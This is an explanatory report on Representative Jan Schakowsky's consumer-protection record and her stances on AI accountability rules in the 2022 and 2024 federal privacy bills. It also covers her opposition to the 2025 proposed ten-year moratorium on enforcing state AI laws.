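# Jan Schakowsky on AI accountability and federal preemption of state AI laws

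## Schakowsky's consumer-protection career and the basics of preemption

Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat, has represented an Illinois district in the US House of Representatives since January 1999. The district covers part of Chicago's North Side and many of the city's northern suburbs. Her views on AI law carry weight chiefly because she is the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade. The subcommittee handles consumer protection, product safety and data privacy, and it oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency. A federal bill on what companies owe the people their automated systems evaluate would normally start in that subcommittee.

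Schakowsky has taken part in debates over AI accountability, meaning the duties of companies to test, disclose and answer for the effects of their automated systems. She has also taken part in debates over whether only Congress may impose those duties or the states may as well. In 2022 she backed a federal privacy bill that would have overridden many state privacy laws, but in 2025 she opposed a proposal to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

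On May 5, 2025, Schakowsky, then 80, announced that she would leave Congress when her term ends in January 2027, CBS News reported in *Illinois Rep. Jan Schakowsky retiring at end of term*. She was still ranking member on November 20, 2026, when she announced a product-safety bill in *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection, Hold Mega-Corporations Accountable* (2026).

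### From food dates to Congress

Schakowsky traces her politics to a consumer campaign about the freshness of food. In 1969, food packages carried codes that only shop staff could read. According to Brand (2003) in *The Hill Profile*, Schakowsky, then a mother of two young children in the Chicago suburbs, joined five other women to find out how old their food was. They called themselves National Consumers United, questioned stock clerks and store managers until they had worked out the codes, and sold 25,000 "code books" from their basements. NBC's evening news featured the group, and the president of one food company accused them of being communists.

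Schakowsky's official biography, *About Jan*, credits her with leading the fight that put freshness dates on supermarket products. It is hard to establish how much of that change her group of six women caused, but by 1971 the US Department of Agriculture was already studying a Chicago chain's dating program. *A Case Study of Food Dating in Selected Chicago Supermarkets* (Taylor, 1971) found that slightly more than half of the 1,700 women approached knew about the program. Only 20 percent understood that the date marked the last day the store could sell the item. Store managers liked the dates because they made it easier to rotate stock. The study is early evidence that disclosure can fail as a remedy, since most customers may misread even an accurate date.

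Schakowsky became a professional organizer as program director of Illinois Public Action, the state's largest public interest organization, where she worked on energy reform and protection from toxic chemicals from 1976 to 1985. She then ran the Illinois State Council of Senior Citizens until 1990, campaigning for cheaper prescription drugs and tax relief for the elderly. She won a seat in the Illinois House in 1990. In 1998 she won the Democratic primary for Congress against two opponents, including future governor JB Pritzker. The district was so Democratic that the primary all but decided the election. Roll Call's *Progressive stalwart Rep. Jan Schakowsky announces retirement* (2025) describes her as a longtime prominent voice on consumer policy and a senior member of Energy and Commerce, her subcommittee's parent committee.

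### Technology companies as makers of unsafe products

By April 2003 Schakowsky was the ranking Democrat on an earlier version of the same subcommittee, whose name has changed several times. Schakowsky (2003) objected that the federal government had no authority to order the recall of contaminated food sold to schools, and she and Representative Rosa DeLauro introduced a bill to grant that authority.

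By 2006, Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's consumer work covered personal data as well as food and cribs. Her House website that year listed her work from the previous two years, including a bill to make manufacturers test and certify all durable infant and toddler products before sale, and several bills on personal information. She sponsored one of these, the SAFE CALL Act, to combat "pretexting", in which a fraudster calls a phone company, poses as a customer and obtains that customer's call records. The committee used her text as the base for a broader bill that would have required phone companies to get a customer's express consent before sharing any record.

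Schakowsky called herself the leading Democratic contributor to the Data Accountability and Trust Act, or DATA Act, though she did not claim to have sponsored it. It would have required companies to secure personal information and tell consumers about breaches. Data brokers, companies whose business is selling records about people, would also have had to verify the accuracy of the information they gathered and let people inspect their own files. These broker requirements are the part of her early record closest to the later idea of AI accountability.

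Schakowsky remained concerned with what companies hide. In February 2018, she and Representative Ben Ray Luján wrote to the leaders of the corresponding Senate subcommittee about Uber's concealment of a 2016 data breach. By the following January, Democrats had won the House, and they chose her to chair the House subcommittee, as The Daily Northwestern reported in *Schakowsky to chair house subcommittee on data privacy, product safety* (2019).

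As chair, she introduced the Online Consumer Protection Act on May 7, 2021, with Representative Kathy Castor of Florida as cosponsor. It is the bill that most clearly shows her approach to technology companies. It would have required social media platforms and online marketplaces to publish clear terms of service. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Online Consumer Protection Act (H.R. 3067)*, platforms would have had to describe which content they prohibit and how users can appeal, and marketplaces how they notify buyers about dangerous and recalled products. The marketplace requirement connected her earlier work on product safety with her newer work on technology companies.

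The bill's enforcement came from consumer law. Hendrix (2021), in *Reps. Schakowsky and Castor to announce bill*, quotes Schakowsky as saying that a company that did not follow its own terms would commit "an unfair and deceptive trade practice". The FTC could then act against it. According to MediaPost's *New Bill Would Require Social Platforms To Establish Content Policies*, consumers could also sue a company for breaking the law, which lawyers call a private right of action. To allow both, the bill would have narrowed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally shields web companies from liability for what other people post.

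Techdirt (2021), a technology-policy blog, attacked the bill, arguing that platforms facing such liability would take down large amounts of legal speech to be safe. This is a serious objection, and it limits the comparison with unsafe products, because a platform that removes too many posts silences people who have done nothing wrong, while a manufacturer that withdraws too many cribs only reduces its customers' choice. The objection has much less force against rules for software that screens job applicants or sets prices, since companies using it are mostly not publishing anyone's speech. Schakowsky and Castor reintroduced the bill in April 2025, when Schakowsky described it as a way to balance free speech and safety.

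Bills of this kind depend on the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy but has weak tools for punishing them. *Schakowsky, Castor Introduce Legislation to Modernize FTC and Strengthen Consumer Protections* (2026) explains that the agency must go through the Department of Justice before it can seek civil penalties in court. Schakowsky's FTC Autonomy Act would let the agency's attorneys bring those cases themselves. A companion bill from Castor would allow penalties for a first violation of the FTC Act and give the agency a faster procedure for writing rules. Eight days later, Schakowsky, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the FTC's jurisdiction (*Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

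Her product-safety bill of November 2026 applies the same reasoning to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose penalties she considers too low to deter large firms. "Companies must pay the price when they violate consumer safety protections," she said of the bill.

Her Republican counterpart, subcommittee chair Gus Bilirakis of Florida, takes a different view of AI. He opened the subcommittee's first hearing after her retirement announcement with a warm tribute to her. In that statement, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Bilirakis Delivers Opening Statement at Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, he also argues that longstanding consumer-protection laws already regulate AI, that many AI companies are small start-ups, and that heavy-handed rules could put them out of business and give China the lead. He is right that the law on deception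 has no exemption for software. But old laws protect people only as far as someone can enforce them, and the limits on the FTC weaken his argument.

### Floor, ceiling and moratorium

If Congress writes new rules for AI, it must also decide what happens to existing state rules. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. This is called federal preemption. Congress often specifies in an act which state laws it intends to override, and courts resolve disputes about how broadly that language applies.

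Suppose a state requires every company that uses AI to screen job applicants to tell each applicant so in writing before the screening. A retailer with shops across the country sends these notices only to applicants in that state.

Now suppose Congress requires every employer in the country that uses AI in hiring to post a notice on its website. If the federal act is a floor, it sets a minimum and leaves states free to be stricter. The retailer must post the notice and keep sending the letters. Applicants in that state lose nothing, and applicants everywhere else gain a notice.

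Congress could add a clause to the same act forbidding states to require anything beyond the website notice. The act would then be a ceiling, a federal standard that states may not exceed. The retailer could stop sending letters, which would leave applicants in the first state worse off than before. Applicants in states that never had a law would be better off, as they were under the floor. A ceiling can also be high. If Congress had required the letter and also a right to have a human review the decision, applicants in the first state would have been better off too. Their state would have lost only the power to add stronger protections later, but that power matters a good deal when the technology changes every few months.

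A moratorium works differently, because it can take effect without any federal rule on the subject. Congress simply bars states from enforcing their AI laws for a number of years. The state's disclosure law stays on the books, but if the retailer stops sending letters, the state can do nothing about it until the period runs out. No applicant anywhere gains a federal right to know. (The 2025 proposal would have lasted ten years.)

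Companies that want a ceiling have a real grievance. Suppose a second state requires the notice after the decision, and a third requires it before the interview and in specific wording. The retailer must then run three procedures or find one that satisfies all three states. Critics call such differing state laws a patchwork. A floor does not solve the problem, since any state may still add its own requirements. A ceiling does, but how well it protects applicants depends on how high Congress is willing to set it.

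Food date rules became a patchwork. Federal law requires dates only on infant formula, according to the Food Law and Policy Clinic's *FLPC Food Date Labeling RFI Responses Review* (2025), although federal agencies recommend the phrase "Best if Used By" for quality dates. California standardized the wording with a law that took effect in July 2026, and the Harvard Gazette's *Crackers are past date on box. Should I toss them?* (2026) describes a movement for similar laws in other states and in Congress. Two Democrats, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Chellie Pingree, have proposed a uniform national system. According to Packaging World, they argue that inconsistent labels confuse shoppers into throwing away safe food and that one system would also simplify compliance for companies. Consumer advocates as well as businesses have therefore wanted a single national rule in the field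 where Schakowsky began.

Many state officials want Congress to act on AI without displacing them. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, including Kwame Raoul of Illinois, asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing and for a law that preserves the states' ability to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026). Their request comes close to a federal floor, though the power to oversee companies is not quite the same as the power to write stricter rules for them.

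### How a bill moves, and what a ranking member can do

Any House member may introduce a bill, which the House then refers to a committee. The committee usually sends it to a subcommittee, which may hold a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on it. If the subcommittee approves the bill, it goes to the full committee for a second markup. The majority's leaders then decide whether to bring it to the floor, where it needs a simple majority to pass. The Senate must pass the same text before the president can sign it. If the two chambers pass different versions, negotiators may meet in a conference to reconcile them.

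Schakowsky's own bills have stopped at nearly every one of these stages. The Online Consumer Protection Act went to Energy and Commerce the day she introduced it and to her own subcommittee three days later. LegiScan's *Online Consumer Protection Act* (2021) lists no further action, even though she chaired the subcommittee. Two other bills got further but did not become law. The DATA Act passed the full committee 41 to 0 in 2006 but stalled before a floor vote. An anti-spyware bill she contributed to passed the House 393 to 4 but stalled in the Senate.

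Congress can also pass a provision as part of a larger bill. Child-safety rules for cars became law this way in 2005, as part of a transport act. Schakowsky says the rules stayed in the text through conference because she and John Dingell, then the committee's senior Democrat, pushed for them. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium likewise put it into a budget bill.

A ranking member leads the minority party's members on a committee or subcommittee. She makes an opening statement at each hearing, questions witnesses, directs the minority's staff and offers amendments at markup. House rules also let the minority call its own witnesses. She cannot schedule a hearing or a markup, and she cannot win a vote along party lines. She needs the chair's support to pass anything, and Schakowsky has often found chairs willing to work with her. Bilirakis cited the TICKET Act, on consumer protection in ticket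 sales, as a product of their partnership. In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2023), Schakowsky shared credit with him for the INFORM Consumers Act, which targets online sellers of counterfeit and stolen goods.

When the parties disagree, the most the minority can usually hope to do is block legislation. "Most often our victories are measured in having maintained the status quo," Schakowsky told Brand in 2003. That is a poor position for a member who wants a federal AI law, but a better one for a member who wants to keep state AI laws, which stay in force unless Congress agrees to override them.

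## Rules for algorithms in the privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

In 2022 Schakowsky chaired her subcommittee and could advance bills as well as block them. That June she introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152, with Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the full committee, and the Republicans Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington and Gus Bilirakis. It would have been the country's first general privacy law. One section set rules for automated systems that make decisions about people, and it shows in detail what Schakowsky was willing to require of companies that use AI.

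The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022. Schakowsky told reporters she hoped the full House would vote on it the following week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*. The House never voted on it.

### A hiring tool under the 2022 bill

The bill was based on data minimization. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), it would have let a company handle personal data only as far as was reasonably necessary to provide a service the person had requested, or for one of seventeen permitted purposes. A flashlight app, for example, would have had no grounds to record where its users went. The rule would also have limited the personal data that companies could feed into their AI systems.

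The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) defines a "covered algorithm" as a process that uses AI techniques, or computation of similar complexity, to make decisions with personal data or help people make them. The definition includes software that ranks or recommends things, so it covers a social network's feed as well as a bank's credit model.

Suppose a large job site uses such software to score job seekers and shows employers the twenty with the highest scores. The software was trained on records of past hires.

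The first duty would have been to evaluate the software's design and inputs, including the training data, before launch to reduce the risk of harm. This design evaluation would have applied to developers of any size who knowingly built the software to further a "consequential decision". The bill did not define that phrase, though choosing which job seekers an employer sees would very likely qualify. If the warehouses in the training data had hired mostly men, the developer could have noticed at this stage that the software favored men.

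Once the software was running, the site would have had to write an algorithmic impact assessment every year, describing the harms its system might cause and how it limited them. This requirement would have applied only to a "large data holder" that used an algorithm in a way that posed a "consequential risk of harm". A large data holder was a company with annual revenue of at least $250 million, personal data on more than five million people or devices, and sensitive data, such as race, health or precise location, on more than 200,000.

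In the assessment, the site would have had to describe how it designed the software, what data went in, what scores came out, and whether the software was proportionate to its purpose. It would also have had to explain what it was doing about specific harms, including unfair limits on access to jobs, housing, credit and healthcare. The harms also included disparate impact, where a criterion that looks neutral disadvantages a group defined by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability or political party registration.

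The site would have had 30 days to send each finished study to the FTC, and Congress could have asked for a copy. Publishing a summary was optional, so a job seeker might never have learned that a study existed. The site would also have written the study itself, without an outside auditor, and the section did not expressly require it to withdraw software that the study had shown to be harmful. The studies would mainly have given the FTC a record to work from, which would have been useful only if the agency had enough staff to read it.

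The ban on discrimination was stronger. It barred all companies under the bill, large or small, from using personal data in ways that discriminated by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability in providing goods or services. A site that ranked women lower because of their sex would have broken the law. If it ranked people lower for career gaps, and most of those people were women, a court would have had to decide whether that was discrimination. The bill sensibly let companies use personal data to test their own systems for unlawful bias, since bias against women is hard to detect without data on sex.

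The FTC could have sought penalties for a first violation, which it generally cannot do, and state attorneys general could have sued in federal court. Starting two years after the law took effect, a job seeker could have sued over discrimination, but not over a missing or careless impact assessment.

Arbitration clauses might have blocked even that lawsuit. Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The bill made such clauses unenforceable for minors and for claims about physical harm or gender-based violence, but an adult with a complaint about a hiring score would still have been bound by them. In her statement at the markup, Schakowsky singled out arbitration as the area where the bill should do more.

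The bill left a larger gap for job applicants. It excluded information that an employer collects from applicants and uses solely for hiring. The job site's profiles were still covered because the site is not the prospective employer. But a retailer that used its own software to screen its applicants would have had no duties under the bill for that data, and a rejected applicant would have had to rely on other federal laws or state law.

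### The bargain over state laws

The preemption clause barred states from keeping or enforcing any law "covered by the provisions of this Act". According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have overridden the general privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia.

The bill's long list of exceptions let states keep their civil rights laws, their general consumer-protection laws, and their laws on employee privacy, data breaches and facial recognition. The bill also preserved two Illinois laws by name, the Biometric Information Privacy Act and a law on genetic information. The biometric law, passed in 2008, requires companies to tell residents before collecting a fingerprint, faceprint or iris scan, and to get their written consent. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, attributes the law's wide reach partly to the right it gives individuals to sue.

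This compromise would have been good for Schakowsky's constituents. Illinois was not among the five states with a general privacy law, so its residents would have gained a full set of federal rights and kept their state's biometric law.

California had more to lose under the bill. Its attorney general and nine others wrote to Congress that the bill would set a ceiling on privacy rights when it should set a floor, and that states needed freedom to respond to new technology. At the markup, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, offered an amendment to make the bill a floor, but the committee rejected it 48 to 8. According to The Hill's *House panel advances landmark federal data privacy bill*, Pallone replied that the amendment would undo the compromise with Republicans and leave no true federal standard. Eshoo then cast one of the two votes against the bill. JD Supra's *Congresswoman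 Says No to ADPPA* reports that she was also worried about the privacy of reproductive health data after the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion.

Supporters of a single national rule thought the bill overrode too few state laws. *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Review Part 1* (2022), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticized the June draft's long list of exceptions, including the one for Illinois's biometric law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee cited ITIF's estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years. That estimate assumes that every state passes a general privacy law, and only a handful had done so in 2022.

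Privacy groups were less hostile to the bargain than California's officials were. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) disliked the preemption clause but supported the bill. Its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, later explained that EPIC had judged the rules in the earlier bills "largely stronger than existing state laws". She was testifying against the SECURE Data Act, a Republican privacy bill of 2026 (*Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*). In August 2022, 48 public interest groups urged the House to move the bill forward.

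Schakowsky gave similar reasons, though she stressed speed more. "This is not the bill that I would write in a perfect world," she said at the markup, but she argued that Congress had a mandate to act at once. She did not defend the preemption clause in that statement, but she came closer in October 2023, when she said that states were "moving ahead without us" and that she had wanted "something nationwide that would protect consumers", according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site.

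Her case is strong on the number of people the bill would have helped, because most Americans lived in states without a general privacy law and would have gained new rights. It is weaker on AI, because the bill's algorithm rules would also have been the most that states could require. A state that tried to make companies publish their impact assessments or hire outside auditors could have been sued on the grounds that Congress had already settled the matter. The committee voted four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bill would have set those limits just before the technology changed. States could still have legislated on AI in areas the bill did not cover, which would have limited the damage.

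The bill's algorithm section had little to do with its failure. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said the bill had "major enforcement holes", which made Senate passage doubtful. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California shared her state's concern about losing its own protections and did not schedule a House vote. The House committee filed its report on December 30, 2022, and the bill expired with that Congress a few days later.

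### How the 2024 bill lost its algorithm rules

By April 2024 Republicans controlled the House, and McMorris Rodgers chaired Energy and Commerce. She and Cantwell released a draft of a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed* describes the draft's original provisions on algorithms, which kept the ban on discriminatory uses of data and required large companies to get their impact assessments from independent third parties. The requirement for independent assessments would have fixed one of the main weaknesses of the 2022 bill.

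The draft also gave people a right to opt out when a company used an algorithm to make a consequential decision about them, so a candidate on the job site could have refused to let the software decide. Schakowsky praised this right at a hearing on April 17, 2024, giving housing, employment and healthcare as examples. She asked her colleagues to build on the bill's civil rights provisions and wanted stronger protection for fingerprints and DNA.

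Schakowsky's worry about fingerprints was well founded. The version her subcommittee approved by voice vote on May 23 would have overridden Illinois's biometric law, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act clears US House subcommittee*. Illinois had lost the exception that made the 2022 compromise so favorable to the state. Schakowsky twice urged McMorris Rodgers to revisit the biometric provisions, though she did not name specific faults.

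On June 20 the committee's leaders released a third draft without the civil rights and algorithm sections, which had taken up 13 of the previous draft's 174 pages. It also dropped the right to opt out of algorithmic decisions. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told The Record that the deletion would make it "nearly impossible for civil society to support the bill". A group of 55 organizations said they would campaign against the bill unless the committee restored the sections. Joe Jones, IAPP's research director, thought the removal probably resulted from bargaining within Congress, and noted that Pallone now seemed to support the bill.

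On June 25 the four sponsors of the 2022 bill introduced the 2024 bill as H.R. 8818. CDIA, a trade association for companies that deal in consumer data, lists Schakowsky among the sponsors (CDIA, 2024). The same day, civil rights groups asked the committee to postpone its markup and reverse the removal (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership*, 2024).

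Schakowsky appears to have made no public statement about the removal. By sponsoring the bill, she showed she was willing to let it advance to markup without provisions she had praised in April. She may have hoped to restore them there, but she never got the chance because the markup was canceled on June 27. A Republican staff member announced the cancellation in the committee room five minutes before the scheduled start, according to IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled*.

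A dispute over lawsuits stopped the markup. Many Republicans opposed the bill's private right of action, according to the law firm Akin's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024). In a statement quoted on her website's *Privacy* page, Schakowsky said she was "furious that Republican Leadership did the bidding of Big Tech and special ...".

The June draft was worse than the 2022 bill for anyone who wanted rules for AI, because it would have overridden far more state law and offered less in return. Nineteen states now had general privacy laws, and in May fifteen attorneys general had asked Congress not to override them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned that the federal bill would be weaker than the state laws it replaced. The committee had also found a loophole for data processed on people's own devices.

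### The AI risks Schakowsky has addressed

Schakowsky's statements at hearings follow the 2022 bill's approach of protecting personal data first and then adding rules for AI. At the subcommittee's AI hearing on October 18, 2023, she said that Congress should return to the privacy bill "right away" and then include AI in it. Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chair, said at the same hearing that the bill's provisions were stronger than any single state law. Two months later, Pallone called privacy legislation with "algorithmic accountability principles" the bedrock of any AI regulation (*Pallone Opening Remarks*, 2023).

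Schakowsky mostly describes harms that consumers already face. In April 2024 she warned that companies use personal data to decide what products people see, what prices they get and what opportunities they qualify for. She also objected to data brokers that help scammers by selling lists of people under titles such as "Suffering Seniors".

At a February 12, 2025, hearing on AI in manufacturing, Schakowsky said that AI could benefit American manufacturing but that the gains "must flow to workers". She blamed layoffs on the Trump administration's policies, not on AI. That May, in *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*, Schakowsky (2025) opposed the moratorium on state AI laws and credited state laws with protecting privacy and data and helping to stop scams. She again called for comprehensive federal legislation.

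In her prepared statements for the hearings of April 2024, February 2025 and May 2025, Schakowsky did not mention catastrophic risks from AI or the possibility of people losing control of it. Each statement is about a page long, and the first two hearings were about privacy and manufacturing, so the omission is weak evidence of what she thinks about those risks.

The 2022 bill would have done little about them in any case, because its duties applied to systems that handle personal data. It might have given a company no reason to assess whether its AI model could break into a power station's computers. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings of people, the bill only required the Commerce Department to publish a yearly report.

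## The 2025 dispute over a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws

On May 11, 2025, six days after Schakowsky announced her retirement, Republicans on the Energy and Commerce Committee released their part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. One section contained the moratorium, which, unlike the 2022 privacy bill, offered people no federal rights in place of the state laws it would have blocked.

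### What the moratorium would have barred

The committee's first wording, which Hung (2026) quotes, barred states, cities and counties from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. On May 22, the House passed a longer version, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces. That version covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" any of these technologies that had "entered into interstate commerce". The ten-year ban would have begun on the day the bill became law.

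The definitions were broad. An AI system meant any data system, hardware, tool or utility that used AI even in part. An automated decision system meant any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Lenders have used statistical models for decades, so ordinary credit scoring would have qualified.

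The House version had two exceptions. States could still have enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty and any law that met three conditions. The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to clear legal obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption. It could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, documentation or liability, unless they came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable software the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

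Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's AI task force, described the exceptions as broader. He said that states could keep enforcing any law that did not specifically target AI, including laws on fraud and deceptive business practices, and he told doubters to read the bill. But a fraud law does not exist to speed up the adoption of AI, so it would have failed the first condition in the text that the House passed the next day. States could have enforced it only if a court had decided that it did not regulate AI. Courts might well have decided that, but a company facing a state fraud suit over its software could have raised the ban as a new defense.

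An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website took the opposite view, warning that the moratorium would "effectively nullify" state privacy laws and leave states powerless against predatory lending by algorithm. That probably goes too far, since a cap on interest rates applies to a loan whether a clerk or a computer sets the terms. The drafters could have settled the question by explicitly exempting all general laws.

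### An Illinois hiring law under the moratorium

In August 2024, Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment, effective January 1, 2026. Employers must give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and firing. They may not use AI in a way that results in discrimination against a protected group, or use zip codes as a stand-in for one.

Suppose a retailer in Schakowsky's district uses software to score job applications, and its managers interview only applicants with high scores. The software is an automated decision system under the federal definition because its score materially influences a human decision. The software has also entered interstate commerce if a vendor sells it across the country. The duty to give notice restricts how employers use the software, so the moratorium would have applied to that duty.

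Neither exception would have covered the notice rule. Its purpose is to inform people, not to speed up the adoption of AI, and it imposes a duty on employers who use AI that those using older methods do not have. A violation leads to a civil case, not a criminal one. Until 2035, Illinois could not have enforced the rule against employers who gave no notice. It was less clear whether a worker could still have sued under the state law, since the ban applied to enforcement by a "State or political subdivision" and did not mention individuals.

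The older parts of the Human Rights Act prohibit job discrimination by any method, and under Obernolte's reading, they would have stayed in force. A rejected applicant could then have complained of discrimination, but would have had little reason to suspect the software without knowing that the retailer used it.

### Schakowsky's case against the moratorium

The day after the proposal's release, Schakowsky called it "a giant gift to Big Tech" (Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Proposes 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations* (2025)). According to Common Dreams, she said it would let AI companies ignore privacy protections, let deepfakes spread, and allow companies to profile and deceive consumers. She also said it proved that Republicans "care more about profits than people" (Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Considers 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Enforcement* (2025)).

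Her subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on May 21, a week after the full committee had approved the moratorium. Schakowsky's written statement argued that the Republican bill "only takes away" consumers' rights, and it discussed both state protections and the need for a federal law. Her spoken remarks were looser and angrier. According to the hearing record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), she called the ten-year period "insane" and "reckless" and said that the right length was "zero time". She spoke mostly about scams, and her opening did not mention state laws or call for a federal one.

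The written version is the better argument because it fits her record. In it, she objects to taking away state protections without replacing them. "Zero time" rules out any pause, however short and whatever Congress offers in return, which is hard to reconcile with her support for a federal privacy law that would have stopped several states from enforcing their own.

In her statements, Schakowsky claimed that state laws were already protecting people, that no federal law would take their place, that Congress had never given another product such a pause, and that large technology companies would benefit. The hearing examined all four claims. Three of the four witnesses favored a single national approach: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank; Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce; and Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. Amba Kak of the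 AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, opposed the moratorium.

### Whether existing law was enough

Thierer denied that the moratorium would leave consumers unprotected. He said that laws against unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights laws and court-made standards already covered harms from AI. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's statement that the state's consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws applied to AI as they would in any other context. He added that states could also pass new rules if they were technology-neutral and did not interfere with interstate commerce.

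While questioning witnesses, Schakowsky asked Kak which dangers most needed regulation. Kak named scams and manipulative AI companions, opaque systems that affect people's education, housing and healthcare, and secret algorithms that use personal data to raise prices or lower wages. Without state AI laws, she said, people would have to rely on slow, costly and complicated lawsuits, and some harms could not be put right afterward. She had earlier described a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself after using a chatbot.

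Kak's point about timing is the best answer to Thierer. General laws mostly let people seek a remedy after harm occurs, while a notice rule like the one in Illinois applies beforehand. Two of her other examples complicate her case, because state agencies ran the systems that cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. States can therefore cause harm as well as protect against it. However, some of the laws at risk under the moratorium were rules on how states themselves buy and use AI.

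Heather made an argument similar to Thierer's when discussing New Orleans, where police had secretly used facial recognition despite a city ordinance. He said the problem was enforcement, not AI, because a rule already existed. But the ordinance was a local restriction on an AI technology, so the moratorium might have prevented the city from enforcing the rule he relied on.

Some of the state laws were also not yet protecting people in May 2025. Illinois's hiring law would not take effect for another seven months, and Colorado had not yet enforced its broader AI law. The argument that state laws were protecting people was stronger for deepfakes. Kak said that about half of the AI bills proposed in the states dealt with them and that states had acted well before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. President Trump had signed that act two days before the hearing. It requires platforms to remove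 sexual images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within two days of a victim's request.

### Whether Congress would have filled the gap

"No one wants this to be 10 years," Obernolte said of the moratorium, adding that he would like it to last months. The long period was meant to get everyone to negotiate. He argued that states had become attached to their own privacy laws and were now the main opponents of a national one, and he wanted Congress to legislate before the same thing happened with AI.

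California's resistance to the 2022 privacy bill is some evidence for his view. But the 2024 bill stalled largely over individuals' right to sue, which had little to do with the states' pride in their laws.

Schakowsky gave the rest of her opening time to Lori Trahan, who agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers but thought the moratorium would make Congress less likely to fix it. The incentives support her view. Companies that dislike state rules have a reason to accept a federal law that replaces them, and a moratorium would have given those companies relief before such a law passed. Consumer groups would still have had strong reason to want a federal law, but much less to offer in exchange.

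Bhargava wanted Congress to write a national framework. He told the subcommittee that a complete absence of guardrails could cause real harm, and he was willing to require developers to publish model cards, short documents on an AI model's purpose, limits and training data, if the requirement stayed minimal. Obernolte counted him as supporting the moratorium with caveats, but most of his testimony supports a federal limit on state regulation combined with some federal protections. Heather's remark that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately supports the same approach, because the European Union adopted a detailed AI law for all of its members rather than simply telling them to stop enforcing their own.

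Obernolte's task force had been more cautious. According to Frank Pallone's statement at the hearing, its report recommended that Congress study preemption and, if it did override state laws, define precisely which ones. Kim Schrier, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed passing national protections first and addressing preemption later. That order would have removed most of Schakowsky's objection, but left companies subject to differing state laws until Congress agreed.

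### The 1998 precedent

Schakowsky's argument was weaker when she said of the ten-year pause, "We haven't done that for anything else," because Congress had used a moratorium to help a young technology before. Thierer pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing certain taxes on the internet. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had cited the same law that month as a model for an AI bill. Many people credit Congress's light-touch approach with helping American internet companies grow.

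The precedent is narrower than the proposal, though. The 1998 act dealt with taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online commerce. States could still prosecute an online seller for fraud or order it to recall a dangerous product. States can also replace lost tax revenue, but someone denied a job because of faulty software may have no substitute for the lost protection.

The act's later history also suggests that a pause might not be as short as Obernolte hoped. Congress first set the tax moratorium at three years, then extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

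### Who would have gained

Supporters answered the charge that the moratorium was a gift to Big Tech by arguing that differing state laws were harder on small companies. Obernolte said large companies can afford to comply with many different laws, while "two innovators in a garage" cannot. Bhargava had founded a digital-asset company that operated under different rules in different states, and he found it hard to compete with larger firms because he lacked their lawyers and compliance staff. A fixed cost does weigh more heavily on a small company, so the moratorium could have helped start-ups more in proportion to their size, even if the largest companies saved more money in total.

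Kak replied that small businesses also buy AI and need protection from sellers who exaggerate what it can do. She argued that start-ups already depend on a few large companies for computing power and data. State rules that make those companies disclose more could help the smaller firms that build on their models. Neither side offered evidence on which effect would be larger.

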